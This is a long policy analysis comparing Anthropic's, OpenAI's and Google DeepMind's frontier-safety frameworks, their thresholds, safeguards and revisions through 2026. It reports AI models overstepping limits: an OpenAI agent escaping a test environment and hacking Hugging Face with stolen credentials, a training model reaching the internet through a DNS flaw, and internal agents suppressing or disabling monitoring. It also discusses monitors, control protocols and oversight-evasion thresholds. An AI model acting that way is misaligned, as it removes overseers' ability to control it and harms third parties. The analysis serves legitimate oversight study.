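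Anthropic withdrew the promise in version 2.1, in late March 2025, less than two months before it first activated ASL-3. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might reach a dangerous level in biology long before it could automate research, so a single ASL-4 for everything made little sense. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

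The explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic left the higher levels almost undefined. In version 2.2, it settled only that the ASL-4 security standard would protect against theft by states. It would define the rest in a future update, and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that needed it. A commitment to meet a standard means less when the company has yet to write the standard. If a model had approached CBRN-4, Anthropic would have been drafting the rule with that model in view, and avoiding this is a main reason to set limits in advance.

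### The affirmative case

At AI R&D-4, Anthropic required ASL-3 security and an affirmative case that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals (goals that their developer did not intend) and explain how the company had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. The case would draw on evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment, and on mitigations such as monitoring. This requirement is close to a safety case and is an assurance standard, while the rest of Anthropic's tiers use safeguard standards.

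The threshold suits a safety argument because filters and locks address human attackers. A model that can do a researcher's job has legitimate access to the company's code and experiments, and the worry is what it might do with that access. No set of controls was known to deal with this. In 2023 Anthropic had written that giving affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today", and had placed the affirmative case in its sketch of ASL-4. Version 2 brought the requirement forward without saying how strong the case had to be or what level of risk was acceptable.

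Anthropic first checked whether a model could carry out a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. A model that could not do so could not automate a researcher, so failing this easier test ruled out both AI research thresholds. Once models passed it, Anthropic had to test for the thresholds themselves, which proved difficult. On 10 February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but added that ruling it out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

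So the affirmative case never formally became due, although Anthropic did much of the work it would have required. The company removed the requirement two weeks later.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action by governments and other companies. Second, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards at higher levels alone. For example, Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help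 from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have written an ASL-4 that was easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

The third reason is convincing for security. It explains less well why Anthropic had to drop the affirmative case, since a company can write one without help from its rivals. But if the case had failed, Anthropic would have had to stop while others continued. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that if one developer pauses while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

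The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding. Anthropic mostly recommends that companies make a strong argument that a risk is low instead of following a list of controls, which it now considers "overly rigid" for future models. The policy uses the term ASL only for protections that already exist.

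The most detailed outside assessment is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They observe that Anthropic previously started from a high level of safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not keep up, but now starts from a lower level that it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

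Anthropic had been moving in this direction since 2023. Under its first policy, it measured a model's danger against a world without other companies' language models, because a rival's dangerous model did not excuse its own. It could loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. A footnote in version 2 let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if any other developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Version 3 made this idea central to the policy.

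Anthropic retains a narrow commitment to delay. If it has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with highly capable models can make such arguments, Anthropic will delay as needed to match their overall protection. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it may still pause in other circumstances, but the policy does not require it to.

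### How binding the old policy was

On the day of the rewrite, Karnofsky, who had led it, published a defence in a personal capacity, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expects some people to be upset about the loss of "hard commitments". He argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The headings show that he also addresses harder objections, including whether Anthropic is signalling that it would be the first to defect from a voluntary pause, and why it could not have waited until the last possible moment.

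Some readers had gotten that impression from Anthropic's own staff. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one recalls that in almost every conversation about the policy, employees had called it an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. This reader says Karnofsky was an exception, because his statements had seemed consistent over the years. Another reader disagrees and points out that Karnofsky also wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments.

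Sceptics had never relied on the promise. An earlier post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, called Anthropic's presentation of the policy misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause and the company was unlikely to pause. After the rewrite, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever had any faith in the policy, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

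The 2023 text partly supports both sides. It commits Anthropic, in bold type, to pause whenever its ability to scale outstrips its ability to comply. It also lets the board approve changes to the policy, so the commitment held only as long as the company chose to keep it.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and ended with a more positive one. They think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore credible warning, and they doubt that publishing a report of high risk would have the same effect. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency, and they argue that a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation. They also think Anthropic could have promised more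 on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

On the other side, they point out that Anthropic has not lowered any existing protection, and they argue that an open change is better than a promise the company would not have kept, especially as the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. This argument depends on their prediction, which they had already made, that Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Anyone who believes it would have paused should see the change as a much greater loss.

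### Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic now publishes two kinds of document in place of its old commitments. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and the company publicly grades its progress on them. By April 2026 Anthropic had achieved two of the goals by launching research projects on ambitious new forms of security and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is a modest goal, though, and the company replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects.

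Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers every publicly deployed model, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. For each threat, Anthropic must analyse the residual risk and state whether it believes it has crossed the relevant threshold. It must also say whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

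These reports give the public more information than the old policy required, particularly about models that only Anthropic's staff can use. But they do not set a level of risk at which the company must stop. If Anthropic changes a protection described in a report, it must record the change in a later report and should try to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk.

Most of the checking is also internal. An outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that an independent researcher could not judge its conclusions. Williams and Freund complain that, without broader review, Anthropic is assessing its own work. Version 3.2 slightly expanded outside oversight in April by letting the Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, slightly narrowed internal oversight. Fully unredacted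 reports now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, who had been well placed to notice important omissions from the public version.

### The thresholds that remain

Version 3.4 still has capability thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons, but no longer lists nuclear and radiological weapons. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers non-novel weapons. It is largely the same as CBRN-3 but also requires that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that reach CB-1.

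The higher threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic asks whether a model can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing such a weapon. The hypothetical team in the test has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets this team design and use such a weapon without one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so help already available from later models still counts.

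Crossing CB-2 adds much less to Anthropic's own duties than crossing CBRN-4 would have. Under version 2, the company expected to need ASL-4 protections, including security against states. Now it promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to an attack, and share with policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them. It includes security against stronger attackers only in its recommendations for the whole industry.

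The research thresholds have changed more. A new threshold covers models with enough access and independence to commit sabotage with lasting consequences. Anthropic promises to describe these models' capabilities and behaviour, and its own monitoring, in its Risk Reports. Anthropic has dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold. The remaining automation threshold, which also defines a highly capable model, is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

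Anthropic has redefined this threshold twice since February. In July it clarified that a model would not cross the threshold by dramatically speeding up research if other factors, such as a chip shortage, slowed progress by as much. Under that part of the test, two equally capable models could fall on different sides of the threshold because of conditions elsewhere in the industry. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and require less demanding safeguards.

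## Safeguards before release or during development in OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Anthropic gave up defining its higher levels before declaring that any model needed them. OpenAI kept an upper level, called Critical, but put off deciding which safeguards it would require. One of OpenAI's models reached that level in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets the High and Critical thresholds in three "tracked categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability if it can measure the capability and describe a plausible way it could lead to severe harm. The harm must also be one that people could not cause without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage,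 far above the 50 casualties or $1 billion in California's SB 53.

### From four levels to two

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" in 2025 because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the remaining levels, High and Critical, as clear thresholds tied to specific commitments. Little was lost by removing the lower two levels because they did not change OpenAI's duties.

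Before the second version, OpenAI's 2023 framework already had one threshold for releasing a model and another for developing it further. In the review *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi approved of this separation.

The bigger change in 2025 was in how OpenAI judges safeguards. It had planned to rerun its capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now calls flawed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published when the new version came out, explains the flaw. A safeguarded model usually refuses a plain request and so looks harmless in the test, but a user with a jailbreak may still get the dangerous answer. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately.

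However, the second version is less definite than the first about the highest level, Critical. The same critique quotes a sentence from 2023 that required "dependable evidence" that a model with critical capabilities would not begin critically dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to. The critic found the sentence frustrating because OpenAI never explained how it would tell whether a model would behave this way. In 2025 OpenAI removed the sentence and put off deciding what Critical requires.

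### The thresholds in each category

In general, a model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved |
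| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities | With tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone |
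| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

Some of these descriptions are imprecise. According to the critique, the High threshold for biology could mean helping one novice in ten thousand or all of them. The Critical threshold for self-improvement is more exact. OpenAI's example is achieving in four weeks an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to its o3 model, which implies that the same advance would take about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. Anthropic's remaining threshold for automated research requires only a doubling of progress, although the two companies measure progress differently.

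### What OpenAI has to do at each level

At the High level, the safeguards that must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release differ by category. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI needs protections against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. For cybersecurity, it needs the same protections, plus protections against a misaligned model before it uses the model widely inside the company. For self-improvement, it needs only security controls.

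The security controls for High apply in all three categories while OpenAI is developing the model, so High covers development as well as release. OpenAI requires practices such as strict limits on access to models, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. Its list consists largely of general principles and, unlike Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, does not identify which attackers the controls should stop.

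At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, since such a model could do severe harm from inside the company if someone steals or misuses it or if it acts on its own. For every category, the Critical entry requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The halt on development at the Critical level was a placeholder, as OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Read literally, the condition for ending the halt is also easy to meet, because OpenAI only has to specify the safeguards. A separate duty to minimise risk during development requires the company to put them in place. OpenAI decides when it has met either condition.

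### Two reports and an advisory group

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers before deploying it. It chooses in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The group weighs all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, so a high score alone does not determine its decision.

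A Safeguards Report sets out the ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. OpenAI's procedure calls for a way to measure each safeguard and a threshold it has to reach.

OpenAI's framework suggests claims that the company could defend in a safeguards report. OpenAI could argue that malicious users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitoring will stop them before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. To address the risk of misalignment, it could argue that the model cannot act alone, that the model reliably follows human values or instructions, that overseers would catch it misbehaving, or that it lacks access to the systems it would need to cause harm. One well-supported claim can be enough for each route to harm.

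This is close to a safety case because it uses evidence to support a conclusion about residual risk. But the framework doesn't specify how strong the argument must be. At both High and Critical, the test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk, and the critique's objection is that this test would be right for any dangerous capability. OpenAI also describes its lists of misuse and misalignment safeguards as illustrative, so the framework contains neither a full safeguard standard nor an assurance standard. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on who judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

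The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decisions and can accept residual risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board itself can reverse them. In its recommendations, the group considers what other developers have already released. A separate clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

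### Astra reaches the Critical level

Astra was the first model to reach Critical, just after a serious incident with other OpenAI models. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

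Astra, the new model, played no part in the break-in. OpenAI had been treating models as High in cybersecurity since February. On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced stricter security for the model, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. Monitors would read Astra's written reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, including during training. OpenAI also paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

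OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments.

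In the new monitoring the post describes, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has broken through an important security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring an activity increases the computing it requires by about 20%.

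OpenAI also announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and go beyond it. The press called this a rewrite. Ten days later, on 28 August, the company restarted its largest run under new security requirements.

OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those problems in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during it. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a machine with a well-defended operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

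The threshold requires exploits of every severity in "many" critical systems, but OpenAI's announcement described one browser and one operating system in detail. OpenAI therefore used some judgement in making the designation and leaned towards caution.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

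OpenAI began a restricted rollout on 3 September. It planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then extend it to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users would get the model with safeguards that OpenAI expected to sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

### Who wrote the Critical standard

When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, its framework contained no standard for that level. The company wrote one over the next 25 days, when it already had the model and was preparing to sell it. Anthropic would have faced the same situation if a model had approached ASL-4 while that level was undefined. Writing a standard this late removes much of the benefit of setting limits in advance.

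A short passage in OpenAI's September announcement comes closest to specifying the safeguards, and it describes two required outcomes for a model like Astra. Safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems or carrying out complete attacks on well-defended targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreak attempts, but it did not give the refusal rate below which it would have held the model back, although its own procedure calls for one. It promised more detail in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release.

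OpenAI also decided that it had met the standard. It said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, but testing a model's capabilities does not involve approving its safeguards.

Whether OpenAI obeyed its own instruction to halt depends on how one reads it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The framework uses the word "halt", but some work on Astra continued throughout August under the new controls. OpenAI can answer that the halt never applied to Astra, because it did not find the model to be at Critical until 1 September and had specified the safeguards by then.

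That answer would be weaker under a rule like the one Anthropic adopted in October 2024, which treated a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could make a convincing case that it had not. OpenAI's framework has no such presumption for the halt. It does require extra safeguards during development for any model the company forecasts will reach Critical, and the August controls fit that requirement well.

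### Safety cases for training runs

The new controls did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, which translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

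On 28 September, during that halt, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

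Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on their tasks. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels of recognition that would block a run. They should attack their own test environments, using partly trained models to look for gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. A live monitor should be able to pause a run automatically.

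A developer could tick off most of these measures, but a completed list would not by itself show that a run is safe. Feakins and colleagues' complaint about templates that jump from evidence to conclusion would apply to such a list. Their other main objection, that developers write safety cases only at the end, does not apply to the guidelines, because OpenAI would require the argument before training continues.

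The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. On 18 November, OpenAI described protections for all three stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It relies mainly on isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protections against both misuse and misalignment after release. According to IT之家's summary of the post, OpenAI is keeping the safety case process and demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, even though this slows its releases.

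This moves OpenAI towards an assurance standard, but the Critical level applies to a model with a particular dangerous capability, while the proposed documentation would apply to every frontier training run of this kind. Under that proposal, developers would have to make the argument before anyone had tested the resulting model.

### GPT-6.1 Terra

On 27 October OpenAI released a second model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, GPT-6.1 Terra. Astra, the first, was an expensive flagship launched cautiously, whereas Terra is a cheap model for routine office work. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* gives OpenAI's example of such work, reading invoices and typing the details into accounting software. OpenAI made Terra available to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users in ChatGPT Work and Codex, and to outside developers. It charges $1 per million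 input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, half the price of Terra's predecessor.

Terra keeps the protections that OpenAI built for Astra. OpenAI's framework allows this because the company expects most deployments to reuse existing safeguards. The framework also sets no limit on how widely OpenAI may release a Critical model once the risk is low enough. Within eight weeks, the level meant for unprecedented threats had therefore become compatible with a mass-market product.

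Reusing the safeguards is reasonable if they work as well on Terra, but Terra's lower price can affect how well they work. One measure OpenAI suggests for testing a safeguard is how often attackers succeed with a given amount of resources. Terra costs a tenth as much per token as Astra, so an attacker with the same budget can buy ten times as many tokens to search for a jailbreak. Monitoring and account bans would still limit such an attacker, and Terra is weaker than Astra on the hardest coding tasks. A Safeguards Report for Terra would need to consider these points separately rather than rely on Astra's result.

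### The unfinished revision

OpenAI does not appear to have replaced its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Its September post on safety cases said that a framework to codify the new practices was still in progress, and Help Net Security's report on Terra still used the 2025 definition of Critical. The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company complies with laws such as SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

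The gap matters most for the other two categories. The safeguards OpenAI devised for Astra address hacking and models that exceed their authority. They do not establish how to work safely on a model that can design a new pathogen or one that can automate AI research. If a model reached Critical in either category under the 2025 text, OpenAI would again have to halt development and write the standard after it already had the model.

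### Whether the Critical level changed anything

The April 2025 critique anticipated much of this. The critic noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never stated what level of assurance would be enough. The critic saw the upper level as a nearly empty promise, since OpenAI had committed only to doing something adequate and had reserved the right to decide what that was. The critic also expected OpenAI's leaders to do whatever they wanted, regardless of what the advisory group or the board thought.

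The critic also objects that a model might undermine its safeguards only rarely, or only when it is not being tested, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that the model is safe. This objection applies to Astra's perfect record in the Hugging Face test. OpenAI describes monitoring as a second layer of defence for this reason. But in early October the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's account of California's lawsuit.

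The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed that suit on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and that its promises about safety were deceptive. As reported, the suit concerns the company's general conduct and does not depend on the Critical level. An OpenAI spokesman replied that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident.

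OpenAI defends its rules more broadly by saying that they changed what it did. It says that the framework has guided it through earlier transitions, and that securing its research after the summer's events caused great cost and delay. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's leaders acknowledged in a later post that the September pause had hurt the company competitively. The post proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

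The defence is partly right, because some changes followed directly from the finding on 7 August. OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and evaluation, and held Astra's workloads to its strictest security requirements. A company without a Critical level would have had no predefined point at which to take either step.

The longest pauses are harder to attribute to the capability level. In its September announcement, OpenAI linked the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face incident, although its August post had cited both the incident and Astra's capabilities. The 11-day halt followed an actual escape. Without the July break-in, OpenAI might have given Astra much lighter controls and still declared that they met the standard, and nothing in the framework would have shown outsiders that the declaration was wrong.

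Outsiders may soon be better able to judge OpenAI's safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company signed agreements in November with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They will get access to internal models, code, training data and monitoring systems, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says reports will follow. Under the 2025 framework, its leadership still decides whether to continue a run or release a model.

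## Stronger arguments for higher levels in Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, requires more argument at its upper tier than at its lower one. OpenAI, by contrast, tests whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk at both of its levels. The upper tier in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) consists of Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The lower tier, new in this version, consists of Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), at which the harm would be significant but not severe. Google must assess a model's residual risk at either kind of level, but only a CCL also requires a safety case.

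### From capability test to release

Google tests a new frontier model against the framework's levels before first releasing it outside the company. In these "early warning evaluations", testers give the model tools and extra computing power, because outsiders are likely to build systems around it with both. Later versions of the same model first get a less intensive check, based largely on general benchmarks. Google repeats the full assessment only if a version has gained abilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting its risk. It can also skip the assessment for a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it decides the risk would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a level.

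If the tests indicate that a model is below every level, Google deems its risk acceptable. This is the simplest form of the inability argument, and Google does not have to write a safety case for it. The judgment that such a model's risk is acceptable therefore depends mostly on the tests.

When a model reaches a misuse level, Google builds safeguards, tests them and assesses the remaining risk. It can consider how hard the safeguards are to get round, what would happen if they failed, how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what rivals' models already allow. An internal body, which Google calls only the "appropriate governance function", must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google gives outsiders access to the model. If the model has reached a CCL, this body must also review a safety case.

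For research automation and misalignment, Google must also complete the same steps before high-risk internal deployments. Google's examples of such deployments are using a model to build the company's security infrastructure or to automate machine-learning research. A model with misaligned goals could do damage in these roles even if no customer used it.

None of these reviews applies to further training. Google's only condition for continuing to develop a model at a CCL is adequate security for its weights, whereas OpenAI's Critical level also requires safeguards during development. Google could therefore keep training a model at its highest capability level before anyone had written a safety case.

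### The levels and their security

| Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift (TCL) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm | None stated |
| CBRN uplift 1 (CCL) | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber uplift 1 (CCL) | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
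| Harmful manipulation 1 (CCL, exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness (TCL) | Understands its own situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | None stated |
| Machine-learning research acceleration 1 (CCL) | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Level 3 |
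| Machine-learning research automation 1 (CCL) | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Level 4 |

The misuse CCLs are partly risk thresholds, because the expected harm depends on the world as well as the model. Suppose N groups a year attempt an attack that would do harm H, and the model raises each group's chance of success from p₀ to p₁. The model then adds expected harm of

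N × (p₁ − p₀) × H.

If each of 20 groups became more likely to carry out an attack that would kill 5,000 people, with its yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, expected deaths would rise by 500 a year. Google gives no figure for deciding whether this is severe, although OpenAI's framework gives one.

The missing figure matters more now that there are two CBRN levels. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI points out that the levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", a distinction Google does not explain. Two careful assessors could agree on how much a model helps and still place it at different levels.

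A model reaches the stealth level when Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. The burden of proof is therefore on Google, and weak evidence brings a model to this level sooner. The GovAI researcher considers this arguably the most important TCL but finds its definition notably vague, since it is unclear which tests would determine whether a model has reached it.

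This level is also not really a step towards the two research CCLs. A model could automate a research team's work without being any good at evading oversight, and so reach the upper tier without ever having been in the lower one.

A different problem with the acceleration level is that a model reaches it only after people have used it to speed up AI development, so Google could confirm that a model had reached it only once the faster progress had begun. Google can use its own rate of progress as evidence, as well as tests. It reasons that outsiders may try harder than its testers to draw out a skill such as hacking, but are unlikely to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does.

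The security levels follow a scale by RAND, though Google adopts RAND's goals and not its specific measures. Google added level 2+, which extends RAND's second level with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, for example through background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and a round-the-clock search for intruders. Level 3 may add measures that stop any one person from getting access alone, and level 4 may isolate the weights further and strengthen data centres.

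Google accepts that states might want to steal a model that is very good at cyberattacks. It still recommends only security level 2+ for such a model, because automated defences could limit the damage and tighter security would slow innovation. For full research automation it recommends level 4 despite the slower innovation, because a thief with enough computing power could soon build something much more dangerous. It adds that the whole industry would have to adopt level 4.

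### Alert thresholds and how Google can move them

A model might reach a CCL between full assessments, so Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. If capability rises by g points a month and assessments are t months apart, this safety margin should be at least g × t. Suppose the CCL is at 80 on some test, models gain two points a month, and Google runs a full assessment every six months. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 68. If the rate of progress doubles, Google has to lower the threshold to 56 or run full assessments every three months, and the framework allows either.

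When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the CCL and writes a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of the safeguards and security measures required at the CCL. But if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

Google can have a good reason to move the threshold, since one that every new model crosses is no longer informative. But the company would be moving it after its own model had crossed it, while it had a product to release, and the framework doesn't require it to publish the old and new thresholds or get anyone outside the company to agree. Under version 3.0, if a model in the same situation was still quite distant from a CCL, Google might instead add further assessments that would show when stronger safeguards were needed.

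### What the framework fixes

Google requires safeguards, an assessment and an internal decision before release, and a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL) always needs a safety case. Google leaves most of the content of these requirements unspecified.

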